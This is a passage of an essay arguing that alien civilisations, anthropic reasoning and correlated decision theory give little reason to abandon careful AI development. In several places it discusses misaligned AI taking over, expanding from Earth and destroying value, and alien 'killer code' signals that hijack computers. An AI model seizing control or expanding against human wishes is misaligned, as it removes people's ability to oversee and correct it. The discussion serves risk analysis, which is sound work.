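This result depends heavily on the payoffs. Naudé mentions that a strike could reveal the attacker's position, but the game does not include this risk. If there is a chance r that somebody else notices the strike and destroys the attacker, and the attacker's loss would be L, then striking is worthwhile only if δ > r × L. If many hidden civilisations are ready to strike, r might not be small.

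Even if alien AI is as hostile as Naudé fears, it is a poor reason to hurry AI development. He cites Hanson's estimate that we should encounter a grabby civilisation in around 500 million years. If that is the average wait, the chance that one arrives in any given decade is about 1 in 50 million. A perfect defence ten years sooner would remove at most that much risk, so hurrying makes us less safe if it increases the risk from our own AI by more than that. In Gan's illustrative model of three laboratories, racing saves about four years and raises the chance of catastrophe from 4.1 to 75 percent.

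A superintelligence built to defend us would also have to be aligned, because a misaligned one wouldn't protect us from anyone. Naudé says in one passage that we need an *aligned* superintelligence for protection, and he stresses that nobody has solved the alignment problem. So the need for a defence is a reason to build AI carefully, even if that takes longer.

He could reply that the estimates of arrival times cover only civilisations that expand visibly, and that a hidden one may be much closer. This is his best case, because we know very little about hidden neighbours. Nobody has destroyed us in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life, but we wouldn't be here to observe it if they had. If radio broadcasts provoke attacks, we have been at risk for only about a century, and an attack could so far have reached us only from within about 50 light years.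 But a hidden neighbour would probably be millions of years ahead of us, as Naudé notes, so gaining ten years would hardly narrow the gap.

Naudé calls his paper a thought experiment and raises some of the doubts himself. People may expect aliens to compete for territory because evolution made people competitive, whereas AIs might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another. A very advanced AI might also explore by remote sensing and make whatever it needs locally, so it would have no reason to conquer other planets. His recommendations are also hard to reconcile, because he wants humanity to become rich and capable enough to expand through the galaxy but repeats a warning against looking like a civilisation that expands rapidly.

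His argument does give some reason to build advanced AI eventually. If grabby civilisations exist, a humanity that stayed on one planet for a billion years without such AI would probably be defenceless when it met one. But the argument gives almost no reason against taking an extra decade or century to build it.

An alien AI might also send a signal instead of travelling. Naudé mentions a possible "killer code" that takes over the computers of whoever downloads it, or instructions for a bomb disguised as something useful. A signal travels at the speed of light, so in any given time it reaches eight times the volume that ships at half that speed could. It could also come from a civilisation that never expands. Cook says his model under SIA gives about a 50 percent chance that light from at least one other civilisation at our stage could have reached us by now. But the danger depends on people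 receiving the message, understanding it and then running or building what it describes, which they can refuse to do. A hostile signal is therefore one more thing to be careful about.

### If others would settle the space instead

The replacement version of the futility argument doesn't require other settlers to arrive soon. If they reach our part of the universe in a billion years, they will still have most of its stars to use.

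*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that, for people who care mainly about the far future, the usual case for preventing human extinction is considerably weaker if another species whose lives also matter could settle the galaxy in our place.

Maxime Riché developed the idea further in a series of posts that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. He proposes two hypotheses. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that space-faring civilisations will claim most of the resources humanity could have used, whether or not humanity becomes one of them. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that a space-faring civilisation descended from humans would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as the others. If both are true, whether humanity expands into space makes little difference to the far future, but what humanity does there if it expands still matters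 a great deal.

In Tremlett's symposium, Riché cited his estimate that other civilisations would recover at least 84 percent of our resources. Suppose that all the space humanity could settle is worth 100 if someone uses it well and nothing if a misaligned AI uses it, and that any civilisation that expands, including ours, has a 50 percent chance of having aligned its AI.

| What happens on Earth | Expected value of the space |
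|---|---|
| An aligned AI expands | 100 |
| Humanity survives and expands, with a 50% chance of alignment | 50 |
| Humanity goes extinct and leaves no AI behind | 42 |
| A misaligned AI expands | 0 |

Preventing extinction is worth 50 if there are no other civilisations, because the space would otherwise be worth nothing, but only 8 if there are. An aligned AI is worth 100 more than a misaligned one in both cases, because an AI that expands from Earth takes the space before anyone else can. Other civilisations therefore reduce the value of lowering extinction risk by ten percentage points from 5 to 0.8, but raising the chance of alignment by ten points, in a future where humanity expands, is still worth 10.

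The replacement argument works only if a catastrophe leaves the space empty. An engineered disease that killed everyone would leave it empty, but an AI that killed everyone would usually survive and, on the common view, expand. The argument therefore weakens the far-future case for preventing pandemics much more than the one for alignment.

Participants in the symposium repeatedly had to make this distinction. The philosopher Will MacAskill pointed out that an AI takeover could cause human extinction without ending all intelligent life from Earth. He estimated a roughly 1 to 5 percent chance that this century we pass a point of no return towards the extinction of all such life. Riché likewise treats extinction risks and alignment risks as separate kinds of existential risk.

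Riché's hypotheses also imply that, if we are going to lose control of AI, it would be better for everyone else if that AI stayed in the solar system. In the example, a misaligned AI that did so would leave space worth 42 to others, while one that expanded would leave nothing. He therefore suggests a "Plan B", which might include giving early AI systems an active preference against colonising space. Its weakness is that developers would have to instil this one lasting preference in an AI after failing to instil the others they wanted.

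Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Riché quotes, wrote in 2022 that if intelligent life is common, people who care about the far future should take riskier paths in the hope of a better outcome. This would make sense if a failed gamble harmed only the gambler, but a misaligned AI that expands from Earth would also take space that other civilisations would have used. The more neighbours we have, the more such an AI would destroy, so having many neighbours is a reason to gamble less with AI.

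Riché's hypotheses concern the far future. Other civilisations cannot replace the eight billion people on Earth, and he says there would still be reasons to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive in the near term.

### Whether the space would be taken

The first hypothesis can be true only if other civilisations exist and are near enough to reach our part of the universe. MacAskill suggested in 2023 that someone could reasonably assign a 90 percent chance to aliens settling whatever we would have settled. Ord replied that he thought we were probably alone in the part of the universe we could affect, but that the alternative was quite plausible.

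Riché's answer depends on decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of you who will make the same choice as you. Suppose the universe has a 10 percent chance of being crowded and containing a thousand copies of you, and a 90 percent chance of being nearly empty and containing only you. If you count only what your own action causes, you should treat the crowded universe as 10 percent likely. If you instead choose as though deciding for all your copies, the crowded universe counts a thousand times as much, and you should act almost as if you were certain the universe is crowded.

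Riché says the first hypothesis may be largely true on this second approach but could be quite wrong if we count only what each person causes. So the replacement version of the futility argument relies on a disputed theory of choice as well as disputed astronomy.

MacAskill thought that even if Riché is right, the value of preventing extinction would fall by at most a factor of ten. If other civilisations take 84 percent of the space and use it as well as we would, that value falls by a factor of about six. Riché agreed that a larger reduction would require new evidence, for instance that another intelligent species would soon evolve on Earth, or that intelligent life can arise around small, long-lived stars.

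### Whether others would use it as well

Riché's main argument for his second hypothesis is that we know very little about how having human ancestors affects what a civilisation does millions of years later, so he starts by assuming that ours is typical. He also suggests that only certain kinds of species may be able to produce a space-faring civilisation, in which case the successful ones would resemble one another.

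Others give more specific reasons, which conflict. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, thinks humans may be more compassionate than a random alien species, partly because humans value compassion and a random species probably values something else more. But he also notes that minds like ours might suffer in ways we would recognise, so a human future could contain more such suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended their moral concern from their own tribe to humanity and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

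At the symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, rejected the second hypothesis because he has some influence over what humanity does and none over what aliens do. He thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones, so being able to influence humanity's future is worth a lot. Riché replied that his hypothesis is about how good each civilisation's future is on average, not how much difference one person can make. He is right, but he concedes much of what an advocate of careful development needs. If people can make humanity's future much better, care is worthwhile whether or not the average alien future is as good as ours.

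MacAskill raised a related problem. If we could increase or reduce the value of our future by working on it, it is unclear which of the possible values we should assume for aliens, who could also have worked on theirs. He suggested asking whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a randomly chosen civilisation. If we can change our future substantially, we could reasonably conclude that our prospects are quite a bit better, or quite a bit worse.

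John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting other civilisations take over. If so, people who are content to be replaced by aliens should also be content to be replaced by their own misaligned AI. Riché said no, because an alien civilisation has some chance of aligning its AI with good values, and there is no such chance with an AI already known to be misaligned. He regards releasing one as strongly negative.

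Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also expects a future shaped by aliens who have aligned their own AI to be much better than one shaped by a misaligned AI, though less good by our standards than one shaped by humans who have aligned theirs. According to *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future*, he gave a 100 percent chance of utopia if humans succeed in a 2022 essay. He is this confident partly because he defines success as people having solved every problem involved in directing superintelligence at what they would ideally want.

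*Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* objects that AI that only does the tasks people give it wouldn't settle what to do about wild animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds or the risk of catastrophic conflict. If so, an aligned human future might be worth well under 100 in the example, and good alien futures might be closer to ours than Soares thinks. But alien AI could leave the same problems unsolved, and a misaligned AI on Earth would still keep everyone else out of the space it controlled.

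### What a high base rate does to replacement

The example gave every expanding civilisation a 50 percent chance of having aligned AI, which is probably too high if misaligned AI is common. Suppose instead that only 5 percent have aligned AI. If humanity goes extinct, others still take 84 percent of our space, but what they do with it is worth 4.2 instead of 42.

If Earth is typical, its survival is worth only 5, so preventing extinction gains 0.8 over the 4.2 that replacement civilisations would provide. But an aligned AI on Earth would be worth 100, nearly 24 times as much as the replacements. If care could raise Earth's chance of alignment to 50 percent, survival would be worth 50 and preventing extinction would gain 45.8, almost as much as if there were no aliens. Other civilisations are therefore poor substitutes for a careful one when misaligned AI is common.

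A defender of replacement could answer that the outcome depends on who gets the space, not on how many civilisations produce misaligned AI. Suppose that 95 percent of civilisations produce misaligned AI but only 1 percent of those AIs expand, while half of the remaining civilisations expand with an aligned AI. About 72 percent of the expanding civilisations would then be aligned, so the replacements would be fairly good. Earth's misaligned AI would also probably not expand, which would leave room for them. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that 99 out of 100 misaligned AIs never expand, and the reasons for expecting that are weak.

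The defender could also argue that misaligned AIs wouldn't use the space so badly. MacAskill thinks it at least 80 percent likely that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over. Their lives might be good, but they might also be terrible, and he has warned elsewhere about misaligned AI that promotes suffering. Suppose a misaligned AI's use of the space is worth 80 instead of nothing, and an aligned AI's is worth 100. Alignment on Earth then adds only 20 to the value of the far future, but it would add the same amount in an otherwise empty universe. The case against care would then depend on misaligned AI being nearly as good as aligned AI, whether or not other civilisations exist.

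## What a high failure rate implies for action

Someone who believes care is probably futile can still have good reason to be careful. Nobody knows which kind of world we live in, so deciding sensibly means adding up what care would achieve in each kind we might live in.

### Adding up the possible worlds

Suppose there are only two possibilities. In the hopeful world, care raises Earth's chance of avoiding catastrophe by ten percentage points. In the futile world, it adds nothing. If each is 50 percent likely, the expected gain is

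0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 percentage points.

Concluding that care makes no difference because it probably makes none replaces the expected gain of five points with zero. Only certainty that we live in the futile world would justify that. Someone 99 percent sure of it should still expect a gain of a tenth of a percentage point, which for the eight billion people now alive is equivalent to eight million lives.

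Suppose careful development raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points in a hopeful world and makes no difference in a bleak one, but costs the same in both. If the two worlds are equally likely, care raises the chance by 5 points on average. It is then worthwhile if 0.05 × V > C, where V is the value at stake and C is the cost of care, so V must be more than 20 times C. For someone certain of the hopeful world, V would only have to be more than 10 times C.

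The stake, V, may also differ between worlds. If P is the probability of a world and Δ is how much care raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe there, the full condition is that the sum of P × Δ × V over all worlds exceeds C. The forum post *Which World Gets Saved* suggests that we may have to consider which world our efforts would save. For example, if care works mainly in worlds with good institutions, the futures it saves may be better than average. A world in which care backfires, as in the argument about the doomed climber, reduces the sum.

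### Counting the civilisations

Now suppose that the hopeful world contains one civilisation at our stage and the futile world contains a million. The SIA doomsday argument relies on this pattern, in which nearly all civilisations fail in the worlds that have many like ours. SIA multiplies the odds of the futile world by a million, so the hopeful world's probability falls from 50 percent to about one in a million. The expected gain falls from five percentage points to one in ten million, so care is worthwhile only if V is more than about ten million times C.

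Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) proposes a way to decide without choosing between SIA and SSA. It starts from the idea, which Riché also uses, that you should choose as though deciding for all your copies. Armstrong extends this to every decision linked to yours and uses the probabilities an outsider would assign without taking your existence as evidence.

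He illustrates the theory with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays x for it and cares about her total winnings, she expects

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

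because she buys the coupon twice after tails. She should pay up to 67p. If she instead cares about the average result per waking, she expects ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and should pay only up to 50p. An onlooker might conclude that the first Beauty follows SIA, which makes tails two-thirds likely, and the second follows SSA, which leaves it at a half. On Armstrong's account, they agree about the coin and differ only in what they value.

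The same method works for the two worlds. Suppose all the civilisations at our stage will choose as we do, and you value total welfare. If they are all careful, the one in the hopeful world gains 0.1V and pays C, while the million in the futile world each pay C and gain nothing. Care is worthwhile if

½ × (0.1V − C) − ½ × 1,000,000C > 0,

which again requires V to be more than about ten million times C. SIA makes the benefit a million times less likely, whereas Armstrong's theory leaves its probability alone and counts the cost a million times. The ratio of benefit to cost is the same.

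Someone who values average welfare across civilisations needs V to be only 20 times C, as if there were no anthropic adjustment, because the average loss in the futile world is just C. But this depends on which population they average over. Armstrong shows that if Beauty also averages over a large number of other people, her price rises from 50p towards 67p. Similarly, if the universe contains vast numbers of beings whose choices have no link to ours, averaging over all of them raises the requirement back towards ten million times C.

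### How large the stake is

For people who value total welfare, the case for care depends on the size of V. If V includes only the eight billion present lives, care is justified only if the resulting losses are smaller than the equivalent of 800 lives, and the losses from serious care would almost certainly be larger. If survival would also lead to 10^20 future lives, the limit rises to the equivalent of ten trillion lives, about a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

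Brian Tomasik works through a similar case in *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He gives a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to a late filter, under which nobody can ever settle other stars. In his example, a late filter allows 100 million times as many civilisations like ours as an early filter does, so SIA makes the late filter 100,000 times as likely as the early one.

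Tomasik nevertheless recommends acting as if the filter is early, because more than 100,000 times as many lives would then be at stake. He wants to prevent suffering, which he expects space settlement to increase, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks more is at stake when there are more future lives.

Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* raises a difficulty for arguments from enormous stakes, which depend on people alive today having an unusual power to shape the long-run future. If that future is vast, people with such power are a tiny minority of everyone who will ever live, and it is surprising to find ourselves among them. It would be less surprising if few people came after us, or if we had less influence than we think. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the evidence suggests that extinction is very likely or that we can't affect its risk.

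Armstrong's treatment of the older Doomsday Argument suggests one reply, which is that such reasoning can reflect values as much as evidence. Suppose two coupons each have a 50 percent chance of paying £1. One pays if humanity survives and its population grows to a hundred times what it would otherwise be, and the other pays on an unrelated event. Someone who values average welfare should regard the unrelated coupon as about 50 times as valuable, because a pound adds little to the average in a huge population. They think survival is just as likely as the other event, even though their preference would look like a bet on doom.

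*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) gives a different reason to put more weight on the near term, based on the possibility that we are in a simulation. Careful AI development also protects people alive now.

### Futile or only nearly futile

The ten-million figure also depends on care adding exactly nothing in the futile world, because even a tiny benefit there would be multiplied across a million civilisations. If care raised each one's chance of success by one in ten million, together they would gain 0.1V, as much as the single civilisation in the hopeful world, and the required stake would halve. If care raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, V would need to be only about 1,000 times C.

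Lukas Finnveden argues in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* that two effects of a late filter roughly cancel. Each civilisation has little chance of settling space, but many more civilisations are making the same choices. The importance of those choices depends on the share of the universe that civilisations like ours will eventually control, which can be about as large with many civilisations that rarely spread as with a few that usually do. A person who values total welfare should then choose what to work on mainly by how likely each scenario was before any anthropic adjustment.

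Tomasik reaches much the same view in a section he added to his essay in 2015, after adopting Armstrong's theory. He scores each hypothesis by multiplying its ordinary probability by the volume of space that planets containing copies of you would settle. The hypothesis that life is extremely rare scores low because your copies would leave most of the universe empty. Once life is common enough to fill most of the space, making it more common doesn't raise the score. He concludes that we should act roughly as if Earth is rare but not extremely rare. He also argues that if the filter is late, helping people and animals now becomes more valuable relative to work on the far future, because more planets have inhabitants to help.

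SIA and Armstrong's theory can still differ over which beings count. In a comment on Finnveden's post, Armstrong compared a hypothesis on which life is certain on Earth and absent elsewhere with one on which every planet has a 50 percent chance of life. SIA gives the Earth-only hypothesis twice the weight, because it makes *our* existence twice as likely. His theory gives much more weight to the second hypothesis, because beings on other planets might reason as we do even if their history is quite different. The result therefore depends on how alike two civilisations must be for their decisions to be linked.

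### Correlated choices

Philosophers disagree about whether links of this kind should affect a decision. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects and gives no weight to anything the act doesn't cause. Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, so it also counts what the choice reveals about the rest of the world.

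Suppose you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms. Each of you can take £1 or have £3 sent to the other, and each wants as much money as possible. According to causal decision theory, you should take the £1, because nothing you do affects what your copy sends. But your copy reasons as you do, so your choices are correlated even though neither causes the other, and you both end up with £1. According to evidential decision theory, you should send the £3, because your choice is evidence of what your copy will choose. You then both end up with £3.

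If other civilisations reason as we do, our care is evidence that they are careful too. Under evidential decision theory, that evidence bears on whether we should be careful, while under causal decision theory it doesn't. Suppose there are 1,000 other civilisations, and each is 60 percent likely to be careful if we are, but only 40 percent likely if we aren't. We should then expect 200 more of them to be careful if we are. If care raises each one's chance of success by ten percentage points, together those 200 gain 20V and give up 200C, which is the same ratio as for Earth alone. So if each civilisation's care affects only itself, the correlation gives someone who cares equally about every civilisation no extra reason for care.

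The correlation between our care and other civilisations' care matters much more when one civilisation's carelessness harms others, as in the arrival version of the futility argument. In the earlier example, a million neighbours each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing an AI that reached us, which left only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that none arrived. Our own care doesn't cause that chance to change, but if it is evidence that all our neighbours are a hundred times safer than the example assumed, the chance that none arrives is about 90 percent. The correlation has to be very strong, though, because if only half of them are a hundred times safer, the chance is only 0.6 percent.

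Anyone who reasons this way must avoid counting the other civilisations twice. Armstrong notes that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses SIA. Combining evidential reasoning with SIA double-counts. Beauty would treat tails as two-thirds likely and also count both purchases, so she would pay up to 80p for the coupon. At 75p, she would lose an average of 12.5p per run of the experiment.

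The table shows what each approach requires in the example with one civilisation in the hopeful world and a million in the futile one.

| How someone decides | How large V must be |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities, Earth only | 20 times C |
| SIA with causal decision theory | 10 million times C |
| Anthropic decision theory, total welfare | 10 million times C |
| Anthropic decision theory, average welfare across these civilisations | 20 times C |
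| SIA with evidential decision theory, total welfare (counts civilisations twice) | 10 trillion times C |

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether causal decision theory, combined with a suitable theory of self-locating belief, can justify the policy an agent would have chosen in advance.

Evidential reasoning can even support the odds version of the futility argument. Suppose astronomers had measured the base rate of misaligned AI as 90 percent, and every civilisation made the same choice as we do. Whether we are careful or careless, all the others chose the same and 10 percent of them succeeded. An evidential reasoner would therefore expect a 10 percent chance of success either way and see no point in the extra effort of being careful. A causal reasoner would consider what effect Earth's care would have, and could still find a large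 benefit.

This requires both a known base rate and almost perfect correlation. Nobody knows the rate, and while it is unknown, our decision to be careful is evidence that it is lower. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem even if the rate is known, because an agent following it chooses the policy that would have looked best before anyone measured the rate. Armstrong describes his own theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory.

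Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, takes correlated choices much further. He starts from Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that you should cooperate with someone sufficiently similar to you because this makes them more likely to cooperate too. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many distant agents who reason as we do but have different values. Oesterheld argues that if we give some weight to their values, they are more likely to give weight to ours.

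This kind of cooperation doesn't require anyone to communicate or to check what others do. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that the beings we help needn't be able to help us. It is enough that other agents, who also face beings that can't repay them, think about the problem in a similar way. If he is right, we have an additional reason to be careful, because a misaligned AI that spread from Earth could destroy things that distant civilisations value. People who keep control of their AI could instead have it respect those values.

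The most basic objection comes from causal decision theory, on which we can't benefit from the choices of people we will never affect. Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning may doubt that the correlations are strong. Two civilisations might both be careful simply because both see the danger. Once we know our own reasons for being careful, we may learn little more about anybody else from our final decision. We also know almost nothing about what distant civilisations value.

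Armstrong also points out that identical agents who want the same things can easily cooperate, but different agents may disagree about who should get most of the gains. They would normally have to negotiate, and civilisations that never meet can't. He therefore considers his theory incomplete for different agents without an agreed way of dividing the gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose website carries Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of work on the idea that this work isn't currently one of its research priorities.

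### When everyone's best plan fails

Correlated choices may also be dangerous. If all civilisations reason alike and adopt the plan that looks best, a hidden flaw in that plan would destroy them all. *Future filter fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) introduces the subject with a story philosophers call Death in Damascus. In Damascus, Death tells a man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day.

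In the Death in Damascus decision problem, Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities a man will go to, so whichever one he chooses by reasoning is the wrong one. If he chooses with a random device that Death can't predict, he has a 50 percent chance of escape. The 2018 LessWrong post *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* applies this to civilisations. If we are typical, we will probably make whatever mistake destroyed the others, even though nobody is predicting us. That mistake might be building AI, or failing to build AI that could have prevented some other disaster. The post therefore suggests choosing at random which technologies to develop and which to abandon.

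The paper also estimates how much random choices could help. If 100 civilisations had failed and random choices saved one in ten, we should see about ten survivors. We see none, so the chance of success can't be much more than 1 in 100. Seven random yes-or-no choices give 128 combinations. If only one is safe, a civilisation that chooses at random has a 1 in 128 chance of finding it, which is poor but better than following a plan that always fails. If all 100 civilisations chose at random, there would be a 54 percent chance that at least one got through.

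Choosing at random could itself become the common mistake, because a civilisation might abandon something it needed. The post's answer is to toss a coin first. The civilisation randomises only if the coin lands heads, so about half of all civilisations would still follow the plan that looks best.

Vladimir Slepnev, a commenter, compared the problem to an exam in which students must guess what fruit the examiner is thinking of. A student who knows that an equally clever student has already tried and failed should avoid the obvious answer, "apple", rather than choose at random. Slepnev at first concluded that randomising never makes sense, since some single answer must be at least as good as choosing randomly among several. He withdrew this claim after considering students who don't know whether they are first or second.

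For example, suppose the fruit is an apple with 60 percent probability and a pear with 40 percent, and two students who reason alike each get one guess. If both say "apple", the chance that at least one is right is 60 percent. If each says "apple" with 60 percent probability and "pear" otherwise, the chance rises to 76 percent. If they know their order, they can agree in advance that the first will say "apple" and the second "pear", so one of them is certain to be right. Civilisations can't learn their exact order, but the post suggests they could use the age of the universe to choose different strategies, which would waste fewer attempts than choosing at random.

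Turchin and Yampolskiy's paper of the same name, an expanded version of the post, lists choices a civilisation could make at random. It might give up nanotechnology, synthetic biology or high-energy physics experiments, change how fast it develops, or adopt a different form of government. They suggest making the choice once, with a quantum device, so that no interest group can influence it. The whole world would have to obey the result, because otherwise different groups would try every option. They call the strategy a last resort, a "plan D".

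They also accept that randomising makes sense only if other explanations of the empty sky are false. As an invented example, suppose the ordinary plan gives a 60 percent chance of survival if there is no universal trap, and a randomly altered plan gives 30 percent. If there is a trap, the ordinary plan always fails and the random one works one time in 128. Someone who considers only Earth would then need to be more than about 97 percent sure of the trap before randomising.

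Someone who chooses as if for all civilisations needs less confidence that the trap exists before randomising. If there are 100 civilisations in the world with the trap and one in the world without it, they should randomise once the trap's ordinary probability is above about 28 percent. Adding more civilisations would hardly lower this threshold further because, given the empty sky, each one's chance of success must fall as their number rises.

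Paul Almond, another commenter, proposed that we adopt a policy of never becoming visible to civilisations that have adopted the same policy. By evidential reasoning, this would make it more likely that others have done so, and the sky might then look empty because everyone is hiding rather than dead. Turchin and Yampolskiy consider this a correct use of decision theory. But hiding wouldn't make Earth's own AI any safer. It would give us a more comforting explanation of the silence, and causal decision theorists don't count that kind of benefit.

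Random strategies are a poor choice for dealing with misaligned AI. Turchin and Yampolskiy leave AI off their list of technologies to give up at random, partly because safe AI could help with other dangers and partly because an expanding AI is an unlikely Great Filter. Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018) likewise treats the Great Filter and unfriendly AI as anti-correlated risks.

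We also have no evidence that other civilisations tried careful development and failed. If most of them raced, their failures are a reason to avoid racing. If they did take precautions, they probably tried the easy and obvious ones first. James Miller and D. Felton, whom Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, argue that we should therefore have less faith in such strategies and look for ones that use knowledge unavailable to earlier civilisations. Their advice is closer to Slepnev's advice to avoid "apple" than to choosing at random, and it favours more demanding kinds of care, such as a long halt.

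Humanity can also try unusual approaches without risking its survival on any one of them. Different research groups can pursue different ways of aligning AI, including some that most experts consider unpromising, and test them on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the approach that looks best has a hidden flaw, someone will already have worked on an alternative.
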